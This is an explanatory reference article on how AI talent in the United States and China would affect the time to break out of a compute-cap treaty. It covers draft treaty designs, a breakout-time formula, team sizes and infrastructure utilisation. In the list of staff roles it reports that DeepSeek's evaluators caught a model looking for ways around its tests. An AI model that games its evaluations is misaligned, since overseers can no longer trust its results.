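# AI research talent in the United States and China as a factor in breakout from a compute cap

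## What is breakout under a compute cap, and where do people enter it?

A compute cap is an agreed upper limit on the computation, or the chips, that anyone may use to train an AI model. Training adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model until the model performs well. Training the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. These chips are expensive, few factories can make them, and a data centre full of them is hard to hide. Inspectors can therefore count chips far more easily than ideas or lines of code, so proposals for slowing AI development by treaty tend to start with hardware.

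Agreement between the United States and China would matter most, because companies in those two countries do most of the world's frontier training, meaning the training of models at or near the best capability of the time. If the two governments accepted a cap, each would ask how fast the other could break it. That would depend both on chips and on people who can make thousands of them work on a single job. Many of the engineers and researchers who have done so came from China and work in America.

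### Two designs for a cap

No such cap exists today, but two groups have worked out in some detail what one could look like.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, holds that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written by four members of MIRI's governance team, contains a full draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The draft bans any training run above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither. For post-training, which is any further training of a model after its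 first large run, the ban begins at 10^23 FLOP.

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP by the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download, took about 5 × 10^24. The draft would have forbidden both, and neither is near the frontier now.

The draft also states the limit in terms of hardware. It measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, which can perform at most 989 trillion operations per second in a common 16-bit number format. Any linked group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents, worth roughly $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. The threshold is 16 because that many H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP even at full theoretical speed, and real training runs fall well short of that speed.

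Scher and colleagues argue that hardware limits alone would not hold, because better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less computation. They would therefore also prohibit research that advances toward superintelligence. They would check compliance partly by interviewing researchers, which means monitoring skilled people as well as chips. A council on which the United States and China each hold a veto would oversee the arrangement, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the numbers in their draft are best guesses.

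The other design is "AI 2040: Plan A", which the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published in July 2026. It is a year-by-year story up to 2040 in which the American government makes good decisions and every other government behaves as expected. The project offers it as a recommendation, not a forecast. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, outlines the plan in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The United States and China first take joint control of the supply of new chips. They then trace existing chips through customer records and other means, and move them into licensed data centres that the other side's auditors may inspect. The project estimates that this search would find 98.5% of existing chips. It assumes that a cheating government would use the remaining 1.5% for a secret military programme, and calculates that the programme would need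 more than a decade to yield a decisive strategic advantage.

Plan A limits what models can do instead of setting a fixed quantity of computation. Both countries work under the same ceiling, raise it together, and pause in the mid-2030s at roughly the level of the most gifted humans. Plan A is a compute cap in a looser sense, since the ceiling holds only because nearly all chips sit where the other side can see how their owners use them. Existing companies keep training large models under Plan A, so their staff stay in practice. Under the MIRI draft, nobody could legally run a large training job for years, perhaps decades, so a country that broke out late would have to rely on people whose experience was old or second-hand.

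### What the two governments have agreed so far

The United States and China have held talks on AI but have not agreed to limit training. In September 2026 their officials held a dialogue on AI within their regular trade consultations, the first under that mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), which relays China's commerce ministry. Presidents Trump and Xi then agreed in Washington to set up a channel for AI incidents and a standing dialogue. The American side calls the standing dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and the White House said it would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

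The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The most concrete result was an understanding that a human must take part in any major military decision involving AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it on television the next day (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*), but no written statement from the talks contains it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

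Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Nothing that came out of Shenzhen gives reason to doubt his forecast. MIRI and the AI Futures Project would be unlikely to object to it either, since both wrote for a future in which governments are frightened and want a plan ready to use.

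### Open and covert breakout

Breakout means leaving or violating a compute cap to train a model the cap forbids. Breakout time is the time from the decision to break out until that model is finished. The term comes from nuclear arms control, where it means the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb.

The length of that interval matters because it is all the time the other party has to respond. Scher and colleagues raise this as an objection to their own draft, which lets existing chips go on running existing models. A country that chose to flout the agreement might therefore get to a dangerous model quickly. If the parties dismantled the chips and the factories instead, rebuilding might take a decade or more. The MIRI team accepts the shorter warning in exchange for continued use of today's AI, and relies on verification and enforcement to compensate.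 They compare two states of the hardware but don't address how long a country would need to assemble a workforce, which could take longer than preparing the hardware if the chips were already in its own data centres.

In an open breakout, a government declares that it is withdrawing from the agreement. It sends the inspectors home, uses every chip on its territory and recruits anyone it likes. The other side knows at once. Arms control agreements have ended before. Alexander cites New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, which was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026, and the nuclear agreement with Iran, which by his count barely lasted two years.

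Covert breakout is breakout hidden from the other party. A country that manages it still benefits from its rival's restraint, but can use only chips that inspectors have not found and people whose absence from ordinary work goes unnoticed. Most of the measures in the MIRI draft, such as chip tracking, inspections and interviews, are meant to detect covert breakout. They can do little against open withdrawal, for which the draft relies instead on export controls, sanctions and, at the extreme, disruption of the offending project.

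### How developers make a frontier model

A developer begins by buying or renting thousands of AI chips, also called accelerators, and linking them through a fast network into a cluster. Two kinds of specialist make the cluster usable. Infrastructure engineers keep the chips working together on one training run. Parts fail often at that scale, so these engineers find and replace them and restart the run from the last saved copy. Accelerator-software engineers write the low-level programs that make the chips run fast. These include kernels, which each carry out one operation, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers; compilers, which turn a researcher's code into instructions for the chip; and communication libraries, which move results between chips.

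Meanwhile, other staff prepare the data by collecting enormous amounts of text, computer code and images, removing duplicates and low-quality material, and deciding on the mixture. Researchers then train small models to compare designs and predict how the large run will go, because an error discovered halfway through the large run can waste weeks of the whole cluster's time.

Pre-training is the large run that first shapes the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers). A language model predicts the next fragment of a text, and the training program compares the prediction with the real text, works out how much each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts every parameter slightly. The program repeats this over trillions of words.

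Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model attempts problems, for instance in mathematics or programming, a checking program or another model scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This is a form of post-training, and the MIRI draft's lower cap on post-training matters for breakout because both countries would already have strong models when they entered an agreement. A country that broke out could start from one of those models and skip the step that uses the most compute, provided that more reinforcement learning was enough to reach the model it wanted.

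Papers and published code describe much of this, but not everything an experienced team knows, such as which wobbles in a run's error curve are harmless and which mean the run is about to collapse. Know-how of this kind, which people gain through practice, is called tacit knowledge. The more of it frontier training requires, the less a country can do with capable people who are new to it.

### A formula for breakout time

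The steps above fit into one line:

**T = max(C, P) + R + W/(U × F)**

The formula is this reference's own simplification. It serves to keep the parts of the problem apart, and its letters stand for the following:

- **T** is the breakout time.
- **C** is the time to gather the chips, whether by purchase, manufacture, smuggling or the seizure of clusters that had been running under inspection.
- **P** is the time to gather the people.
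- **R** is the time for preparatory research: data, small experiments, and software for the cluster.
- **W** is the computation that the forbidden model needs, in FLOP.
- **F** is the cluster's peak speed, in FLOP per second.
- **U** is utilisation, the share of that theoretical speed that a training run turns into useful work.

The expression max(C, P) means the longer of the two times. A government can collect chips and staff at the same time, but the work can't start until it has both.

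Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model needs 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the MIRI limit, and that the country has 20,000 H100-equivalents. The training run would take just under two months at peak speed, or nearly five at 40% utilisation. If it takes six months to gather the chips, three to gather the people and four to do the research, the total comes to about fifteen months.

People affect this total through P, R and U in different ways. In the example, assembling the team in one month instead of three would save no time, because the chips would still take six. A team that took nine months to assemble would add three months to the total. A shortage of people may therefore add no delay when chips are also short, but only while the team is assembling. Each extra month of research adds a month to T, whatever the state of the hardware, and engineers who get half the utilisation out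 of a cluster double the length of the run. In an open breakout, C may be close to zero because the chips are already installed and the government only has to take them over, so P matters from the first day.

P depends on migration and on the talent pool, which is the people a country could put to work on frontier training, counted by skill and experience. Most studies count researchers as Chinese-origin if their first degree is from a university in China. This is a proxy for birthplace and does not establish citizenship. A returnee is a Chinese-origin researcher who studied or worked abroad and now works in China. Each returnee with frontier experience may shorten P and R for China, and may lengthen them for the United States if nobody of equal skill fills the vacancy.

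The formula does not account for research that begins while chips are still arriving, which shortens the true time, or for large runs that fail, which lengthen it. W is also not fixed. Scher and colleagues cite one estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, and another that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it about sevenfold by itself. A strong team might therefore spend longer on R to reduce W, which could be the better choice for a covert project with few chips.

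Secrecy also shortens the part of T in which the other side can respond. It can start only once it notices the breakout, so if a covert breakout takes fifteen months and is discovered after ten months, the warning time is five months.

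## How many people can run frontier training?

Estimates range from under 150 people to tens of thousands, mostly because they cover different groups. Some include only people who could lead a frontier training project, some include everyone who works on one, and others include anyone who might contribute after some practice.

### What the staff decide

A frontier project involves at least seven kinds of work:

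- Architecture and scaling researchers choose the model's design and size, and decide which ideas from the small trial models go into the large run. For Llama 3, Meta's main model of 2024, they tried more complex designs and found that the gains did not justify the complication, according to Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues (2024) in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*.
- Data staff decide which text, code and images the model learns from, what to filter out and how to mix the rest.
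- Pre-training staff set the pace of the large run, for instance how strongly each batch of text may change the parameters. When the error curve jumps, they decide whether to wait, return to a saved copy or stop.
- Reinforcement-learning staff choose the problems and the method of scoring, and often manage other stages of post-training too. At the Chinese company DeepSeek they can change the mixture of data while one of those stages is under way, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), its technical report on a model from September 2026.
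- Infrastructure engineers decide how to spread the model and data over the chips, and when to take a faulty machine out of service.
- Accelerator-software engineers decide which operations to rewrite for speed, and how much numerical precision the run can give up in exchange.
- Evaluation staff decide which test results the others should believe. DeepSeek's testers restricted internet access and removed leftover files that might contain answers. They still caught the model looking for ways around the tests.

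One person can do several of these jobs. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report by the Seattle nonprofit Allen Institute for AI on a model well below frontier scale, credits 14 people for architecture, infrastructure and training method and 10 for acquiring data. Four people are in both groups.

Meta deliberately separated some jobs when it developed Llama 3. A separate team prepared the pre-training data and had strong incentives to keep test questions out of it. Only a few researchers who had no part in building the model could run the human evaluations. Grattafiori and colleagues call such arrangements pivotal. Separating jobs also increases the number of people a project needs. A government in a hurry could skip this separation, but it would then know less about how good its model was.

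### Counting the workforce

Scher and colleagues at MIRI estimated the number of AI researchers because their draft treaty would have inspectors track them. They put the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000, and think a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, roughly a million work for the relevant hardware companies, and between a few million and tens of millions have basic technical knowledge of AI.

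The MIRI team extrapolated the figure of 5,000 from the contributor lists that six developers published with their models, which total 2,708 names. The team rounded up to allow for Anthropic and xAI, which publish nothing comparable, and for other companies that may also have able staff. The table gives those six counts and two later ones, one from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's report on its spring model, and one from the September report.

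| Model | Developer | Year | People named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | Google | 2024 | 1,135 |
| Llama 3 | Meta | 2024 | 559 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 2024 | 199 |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 2025 | 177 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 2025 | 168 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 2025 | 470 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | 2026 | 318 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | DeepSeek | 2026 | about 590 |

Google accounts for 42% of MIRI's total. Its list for Gemini 1.5 is almost seven times as long as Moonshot's for Kimi K2, but Gemini 1.5 may not have taken seven times as many people. Companies credit people differently, and some list anyone who had any involvement in the project.

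DeepSeek's reports sort contributors by job, which allows a finer count. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (Liu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) lists data annotators and business and compliance staff separately from researchers and engineers. The V4 report lists 270 people in research and engineering and 48 in business and compliance. The V4.1-Flash report, published about five months later, lists about 465 and 126. More generous crediting may explain some of that growth, but DeepSeek has probably also hired many engineers. Replacing the V3 list with the September list for V4.1-Flash would raise MIRI's sum from 2,708 to about 3,100. If other companies have grown at a similar rate, 5,000 is now too low.

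Company headcounts are a poor substitute for a count of researchers because they include sales, legal and office staff. Anthropic had about 2,000 employees in mid-2025, when Schons, Bermejo and colleagues collected the data for *How much technical talent is there?* (2026). They scored LinkedIn profiles for signs of machine-learning research skill and identified only nine such researchers at Anthropic. They call that result implausible and blame settings they had tuned for consultancies, where such people are far rarer. Measuring a rival country's talent pool from public profiles would run into the same difficulty.

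In a later MIRI paper, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) puts the number of researchers relevant to frontier development in the thousands or tens of thousands, and considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall figure. His estimate is higher than 5,000 because he counts everyone inspectors would need to watch if research itself were illegal, including people outside the big companies. According to one analysis he cites, developers could work out about half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, which a university group can afford.

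The tens of thousands and the 5,000 are useful for different parts of a breakout. An academic with a clever method may shorten the preparatory research (R in the formula for breakout time) or reduce the computation that the model needs (W), but may not be able to keep thousands of chips busy for three months.

Conference counts are broader still. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) reports that Yoan Mantha of the company ElementAI found 22,400 people who had published at 21 leading AI conferences in 2018, up 19% from the year before. About 18% of them, or about 4,000 people, had contributed to work with a major impact, measured by citations. Most of the 22,400 had probably never worked on a training run that would count as large today.

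Consultancies also employ some capable people. Schons and colleagues searched 403 consultancies with about 3.27 million employees and estimated that 1,121 of those employees (80% interval 252 to 3,165), or about one in 2,900, had strong machine-learning research skills. The search was in English and relied on LinkedIn, so it probably missed many people in China, and its definition of research talent may have excluded some of the engineers who operate machine-learning systems. A government would find some of the people it wanted at such firms, but far more at the AI companies.

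### How many people one project takes

Llama 3 is the best case for estimating team size because Meta defined its contributor categories. A "core contributor" worked on the project for at least two-thirds of its duration, and a "contributor" for at least one-fifth. Grattafiori and colleagues list 236 core contributors. If the total is 559, as MIRI counted, the other 323 were contributors.

The lowest staffing consistent with these definitions assumes that everyone did the minimum:

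236 × 2/3 + 323 × 1/5 ≈ 222 people

The highest assumes that every core contributor stayed throughout, and that every other contributor stopped just short of two-thirds:

236 × 1 + 323 × 2/3 ≈ 451 people

So the project employed the equivalent of about 220 to 450 people from start to finish, with a midpoint near 340. This assumes that they worked on nothing else while they were on Llama 3. Meta's definitions cover how long people took part but not how many hours a week they worked, so the true number could be lower.

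Llama 3 was also a broader project than a breakout would need. Meta trained models in several sizes and experimented with images, video and speech. A government that wanted one text model could skip much of that work, and could skip more if it started from an existing model and only did further reinforcement learning. For Olmo 3, 16 people handled post-training methods and infrastructure, though at a smaller scale, where far less can go wrong.

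Other omissions mean that the real effort was larger than the list suggests. The list excludes anyone who spent less than a fifth of the project's duration on it. Outside suppliers are very often missing too. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) thanks Microsoft's cloud division for designing and managing infrastructure for the training run, as well as every OpenAI employee it does not name. Contributor lists also leave out earlier work, such as software that a company wrote for previous models and reuses. In an open breakout, a government could take over a whole company and get all of this. A covert project with 340 people in a new building would have to bring the old software, rewrite it or manage without it.

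Teams have grown more slowly than the computation they manage. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) lists 68 people for Meta's previous generation of models. Llama 3's list is about eight times as long, while its largest model used almost fifty times as much pre-training computation as the largest Llama 2. A project using a hundred times the computation the cap allows would therefore not need a hundred times the staff of a legal one.

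If all of the 5,000 people in MIRI's estimate did this kind of work, they could staff about fifteen projects the size of Llama 3. Many of them do other things, such as building products, so the number of teams is smaller. But a country needs only one team to break out, so any shortage is more likely to be of people who can lead it.

### Whether one veteran is worth ten newcomers

In a 2025 interview, David Luan, who headed Amazon's research lab for artificial general intelligence, estimated that he would trust "sub-150" people with the enormous computing budget a frontier model needs, according to Scher and colleagues. This is one executive's impression, and he may know the American companies better than the Chinese ones, but it is the only estimate here of how many people could lead a training run rather than work on one.

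The case for experienced leaders is that a team can't divide up some decisions. Ten capable newcomers will clean data or write test programs faster than one veteran, but they may be no better than one newcomer at deciding whether to stop a run when the error jumps. In the hypothetical project from the previous section, the training run takes nearly five months. If the leaders discover a fatal mistake halfway through and start again, they lose about two and a half months. A leader who prevents one such failure saves more time than the two months the government could gain by recruiting its whole staff in one month instead of three.

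This judgement is also hard to acquire without access to a very large cluster. Practitioners report that many ideas that work in small experiments do badly at scale, and Scher cites research showing that the benefit of several of the most important algorithmic innovations depends on how much computation a run uses. Few people outside the leading companies have been able to see which ideas still work at scale, and the knowledge gained from that experience is tacit.

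Schons and colleagues have some evidence on how skilled outsiders do without such a leader. They gave eight consultancies a three-day research task: implement a method that makes a model unlearn data in stages, and build it into an existing testing program. Three firms scored above 90%, two earned a conditional recommendation and three fell short. But even the highly competent firms preferred that a senior researcher from outside set the goals and take responsibility for the direction. Eight firms and one short task are limited evidence, but the result fits the idea that a project can find skilled technical staff faster than it can find someone to direct them.

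Companies also seem to keep their leaders from one model to the next. All 13 people whom Touvron and colleagues list as leaders of Llama 2 are also core contributors to Llama 3, as are 18 of Llama 2's 28 core contributors. Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of Stanford University's Hoover Institution found a similar pattern in *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (2026). DeepSeek's seven main papers have 356 authors, of whom 31 appear on all seven. This continuity is limited evidence that the leaders are irreplaceable, since a company might also keep them because they are content, well paid and familiar with its own software.

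Pay offers are more direct evidence of scarcity. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a paper on AI as an instrument of national power, reports that people who are highly skilled at designing and training frontier models have obtained pay packages worth hundreds of millions to billions of dollars. With $200 million, a company could employ 200 engineers for a year at $1 million each. An employer that chooses to spend that much on one person instead must think the 200 engineers could not do the same work, or could not do it soon enough.

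Although the offers are good evidence that companies regard a few people as very hard to replace, they do little to show that a breakout would fail without those people. The paper names no recipients, so readers cannot tell how many people received such sums or whether they had led large runs. Companies also pay for things that matter less to a government, such as depriving a competitor of a famous researcher or reassuring investors. And a two-month lead may be worth a billion dollars in a commercial race, while a state that breaks out of a treaty might accept the delay.

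DeepSeek's recent departures suggest that a strong team can absorb some losses. *DeepSeek-V4* lists 270 researchers and engineers and marks ten of them as having left. At least five of the ten also appear in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), so they were not beginners. None of the ten is listed for V4.1-Flash, yet that model solved 74.2% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, against 62.7% for the strongest version of V4. The comparison is imperfect because DeepSeek had added many people in the meantime, and the ten may have left behind methods that their colleagues still use. The lists also don't show whether any of the ten had led a large run, and losing ten people out of 270 is much less severe than losing most of the leadership at once.

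DeepSeek is the main counter-example to the seniority argument, and its authors' citation counts are further evidence against it. When Johnston and Zegart first examined them in April 2025, the median author had 249 citations, and the median among the regular group of 31 was about 700. These are modest records for a company whose models had just alarmed its American competitors. They suggest that many of the authors were early in their careers, though citations are a rough guide because good engineers may publish little. Moonshot named only 168 authors for Kimi K2, fewer than Meta's core contributors alone.

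Such teams have come closer to the frontier on some tests than on others. By DeepSeek's own measurements, V4.1-Flash scored 74.2% on DeepSWE, against 74.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, a harder set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands, it scored 30.0%, against 43.3% for Opus 5. DeepSeek concedes in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* that its model still trails the leading American models on the most difficult problems.

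On this evidence, a talented team can learn to run large training jobs within a few model generations without hiring famous veterans. But its members learn by running large jobs, which a cap might prevent. The early teams were also following developers who had already shown what was possible, an advantage that a breakout team may lack.

How much seniority matters therefore depends on the cap. MIRI's limit is so low that training even a model like DeepSeek-R1 would exceed it, and several teams without well-known leaders have already built models at that level or above. A country could probably repeat their work with capable newcomers and a few people who remembered how it was done. Under Plan A, the cap rises with the frontier for years, so a forbidden model would have to go beyond anything either country had trained openly. There would be no published recipe for it, and a few dozen people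 experienced in judging unfamiliar training runs could shorten the work by months.

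## What do infrastructure engineers contribute to a training run?

Infrastructure engineers largely determine how long a training run takes, though they decide little about what the model learns. Their work appears in the formula for breakout time as utilisation (U). They divide the model between the chips, keep the chips synchronised and restart the run when something breaks, which happens several times a day on 16,000 chips.

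### Dividing the model between chips

The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. The usual training method also stores records of past adjustments to every parameter. These records need six times as much memory as the parameters, according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which describes how the Chinese company behind TikTok keeps its training runs going. The total is about 5,700 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one copy of the model and its records fills at least 71 chips before the model has processed any text.

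Engineers have four main ways to divide the work:

- In data parallelism, several copies of the model each process different text. After every step the copies combine their results, so that all of them make the same adjustment.
- In tensor parallelism, several chips share the large tables of numbers inside one layer of the model, and each chip does part of the same multiplication.
- In pipeline parallelism, each group of chips holds a few consecutive layers, and the text moves from group to group as on an assembly line.
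- Expert parallelism suits sparse models, which contain many alternative blocks called experts and use only a few of them for each fragment of text. Different chips hold different experts, and each fragment travels to the chips it needs.

Meta combined the first three for Llama 3. It split each layer across eight chips and arranged the layers in 16 pipeline stages, so one copy of the model occupied 128 chips. With 128 copies running at once, the training run used 16,384 chips.

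Chips that share a table exchange results constantly, so Meta kept them inside one server. Whole copies of the model exchange results only once per step and can be further apart. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a later Meta cluster, a message between buildings took 30 times as long as one within a rack. If an engineer puts chips that exchange results constantly in different buildings, most of the cluster can be left waiting.

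Chips also wait when work is divided unevenly. The last pipeline stage of Llama 3 was slower than the others because it also had to calculate the model's error, so Meta moved a layer out of it. In sparse models, some experts receive more text than others and overload their chips. *Piper*, a training program for such models, evens out the load by having chips exchange experts periodically, which takes less than 5% of training time. *Piper* (2026) reports that the program achieves two to three and a half times the utilisation of a leading earlier one, which suggests how much a poor layout can waste.

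Some of these problems appear only as the cluster grows. Engineers in South Korea trained Solar Open, a sparse model with 102 billion parameters, on 60 servers with eight chips each. When they went from 16 servers to 60, training speed (apparently measured per chip) fell by 22%, and they had to change how they divided the model. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report by Lablup, the company that managed the cluster, reports that they gained 13.7% by correcting a mismatch between two number formats and 14.5% by removing unnecessary padding from a calculation. Finding such faults takes someone who can read a timing trace of the whole system and understands the model, the network and the chip well enough to tell which is causing the delay.

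### Keeping the chips in step

*SCOUT* (2026) explains that the chips combine their results at every step, so no step can finish before its slowest chip does, and a step stops if any of its chips stops. A slow part is often harder to find than a failed one because it produces no error message. In one study that Lablup cites, 59% of jobs on 512 to 1,024 chips suffered from slow parts, and these jobs took about a third longer on average.

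Some delays come from ordinary software on healthy chips and don't show up in the model's error curve. Reflection AI, an American company, found two while training Beam, a sparse model it announced in October 2026. One routine for rescaling numbers occupied so much of each chip that messages to other chips had to wait. The engineers replaced it with a different version, which shortened every training step by 10%. The programming language Python was also pausing to clear unused memory at different moments on different chips, so the engineers made every chip do this at the same moment, once every 50 steps, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

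### Saving and restarting

Engineers have to decide how often to save a checkpoint, the copy from which a run restarts. Each failure destroys more work if they save rarely, but saving often with poor software makes the chips sit idle until the data is stored. Each full checkpoint in Beam's pre-training took up 7.7 terabytes, and Reflection saved one every 250 steps.

ByteDance tested how much the software matters by saving a run's progress after every step on 16,384 chips. The method built into Megatron-LM, Nvidia's published training program, stopped the chips for 13 seconds each time and cut training speed to 43% of normal. ByteDance's own method copies the data while the chips keep calculating, and it kept training at 99% of normal speed. The test was severe, since nobody would save after every step with the slower method, but the faster method makes saving that often practical, so a failure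 destroys almost no work.

Storage can also be a bottleneck. In the Korean project, the problem appeared with 60 servers but not in tests with two to four. Five organisations, including Nvidia and the storage supplier, pooled their monitoring data to find the cause. Lablup argues that no single team could have isolated it.

The best-known record of failures comes from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, which covers 54 days of pre-training on up to 16,384 chips. Meta counted 466 interruptions, 47 of them planned for maintenance or changes to the run. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours, and around 78% of those had a confirmed or suspected hardware cause. The run still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training, and only three interruptions required significant manual work.

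A run can't restart safely until staff or their software find the faulty machine. Wan and colleagues recorded how long this takes in ByteDance's clusters. When a failure produces a clear error message, software detects it in about a minute and locates it in two to 15 minutes. But 10% of incidents were hangs, in which the job stops making progress. Engineers spent more than an hour and a half diagnosing one hang by hand.

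Silent data corruption is worse, because a faulty chip returns wrong numbers without reporting an error, and the other chips then mix those numbers into the whole model. ByteDance needed more than eight hours of testing to find the source of one such fault, and Nvidia's diagnostic tool catches only 70% of such faults. In a Meta job on about 32,000 chips, seven machines caused 37 interruptions from numerical errors, and the investigations took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 of the model's two trillion parameters had suddenly jumped to enormous values. Google estimated that such faults occurred every week or two while it trained its Gemini models, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026).

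ByteDance restarts a failed run without first finding exactly which machine is at fault. Its software compares what the processes on different machines are doing and removes the whole group that behaves differently, often eight machines when only one or two are faulty. Spare machines that have already passed their checks take over, and engineers test the removed group later. About 17% of ByteDance's incidents were deliberate stops to change code or data, so the software now holds non-urgent changes until the next breakdown, when the job has to restart anyway. With these methods, a three-month run on 9,600 chips spent up to 97% of its time on productive training.

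### Utilisation and what it does to breakout time

Engineers measure two things that together make up U. The first is utilisation while the job is running:

**utilisation = useful operations per second ÷ peak operations per second**

Engineers usually estimate the useful operations as six for each parameter and each fragment of text, two in the forward calculation and four in working out the adjustments. In a sparse model, they count only the parameters in use. They don't count operations that a chip repeats to save memory. As a rule of thumb, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends aiming for utilization above 40% and looking for a fault if it is below 30%.

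The other measure is the share of time spent on productive training, which ByteDance calls the effective training time ratio:

**productive share = time spent on lasting progress ÷ total elapsed time**

Waiting, restarting and repeating lost work all lower it. Multiplying the two measures gives an approximate value of U for the whole run.

| Run | Chips | Utilisation while running | Productive share | U |
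|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 16,384 H100 | 41% | over 90% | at least 37% |
| Wan and colleagues, dense model | 9,600 Nvidia Hopper | not published | up to 97% | unknown |
| Salpekar and colleagues, old method | 98,000 H100 | about 45% | 44% | 20% |
| Salpekar and colleagues, new method | 98,000 H100 | about 45% | 80% | 36% |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | 6,144 GB300 | 18% | 77% | 14% |

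Beam's figure is low partly because sparse models require more communication per calculation, and because a GB300, with more than twice the peak speed of an H100, is harder to keep supplied with work. The low figure does not prove that Reflection's engineers were less skilled than Meta's.

To see what U does to a breakout, take a forbidden model that needs 5 × 10^26 operations and a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second. At 40% the run takes:

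5 × 10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 10^15 × 0.40) = 1.25 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 145 days

At 20% it takes about 290 days, which would give the other party nearly five more months to respond. Both clusters contain the same chips, so an inspector who counted only hardware would not detect the difference.

The two percentages are close to what Meta reports for its old and new methods on 98,000 chips. Under the old method, any failure stops the whole job. At this scale, Salpekar and colleagues put the time between failures at 18 minutes and the restart time at ten, which leaves eight minutes of training out of every 18. Their new method divides the cluster into 12 copies of the model with 8,192 chips each. When a chip fails, the other 11 copies keep training except for pauses totaling about three minutes, while the broken copy restarts and fetches the current parameters from a healthy one.

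The gain depends heavily on how often the hardware fails. Meta's job on 32,000 chips had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. If each server holds eight chips, as in the Llama 3 cluster, the same rate on 98,000 chips would mean a failure about every 50 minutes, and even the old method would be productive around 80% of the time. *MCCL* (2026) cites another estimate, that the first failure on 100,000 chips would come within half an hour. The 80% figure for the new method is also a calculation from one short test, and Meta has not published a complete run at that size. So the fivefold jump from 20,000 to 100,000 chips probably makes reliability much harder, but the 20% figure is near the pessimistic end.

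A team can improve its utilisation during a run. ByteDance began its dense and sparse runs with simple versions of the code and replaced them while training went on, and by the end utilisation had risen 1.25-fold and 1.58-fold respectively. Suppose the breakout team in the example runs at 20% utilisation for the first 60 days and at 40% after that. It finishes after about 175 days, a delay of one month instead of the five it would face if it stayed at 20%. Each month at half speed adds half a month to the run. If its current engineers learn quickly, a government in a hurry would therefore do better to start with them than to leave the chips idle until it finds the best ones.

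A smaller cluster is easier to keep running. At Llama 3's failure rate, 2,000 chips would have about one unexpected interruption a day, which a few people could handle by hand. But the run would take much longer, so each extra percentage point of utilisation would save more days. A covert project with few chips would therefore gain less from specialists in failure recovery and more from people who can make the model train faster.

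### How scarce the skill is

None of the workforce counts in the previous section separates infrastructure engineers from other technical staff. The very large pay packages went to people who design and train frontier models, a group that may or may not include infrastructure engineers. Their scarcity therefore has to be judged from how people learn the job and how many of these engineers a large company uses.

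Engineers need a very large cluster to get the most relevant practice. *MegaScale* (2024), ByteDance's earlier account of training on more than 10,000 chips, reports that many of the hardest stability problems emerge only at large scale. Even at Meta, such practice is limited. Salpekar and colleagues ran their full-scale experiment once, for a short time, and planned to repeat it when 100,000 chips became available for training again. They add that almost no company can afford to run several full-scale experiments and compare them. They therefore built a program that imitates the large cluster on ordinary processors. It exposed a step that would have taken nine seconds at full scale, which they cut to 0.7 seconds before the chips arrived. Engineers can thus learn some things without the cluster, but this program cannot find faults in the code that runs on the AI chips themselves.

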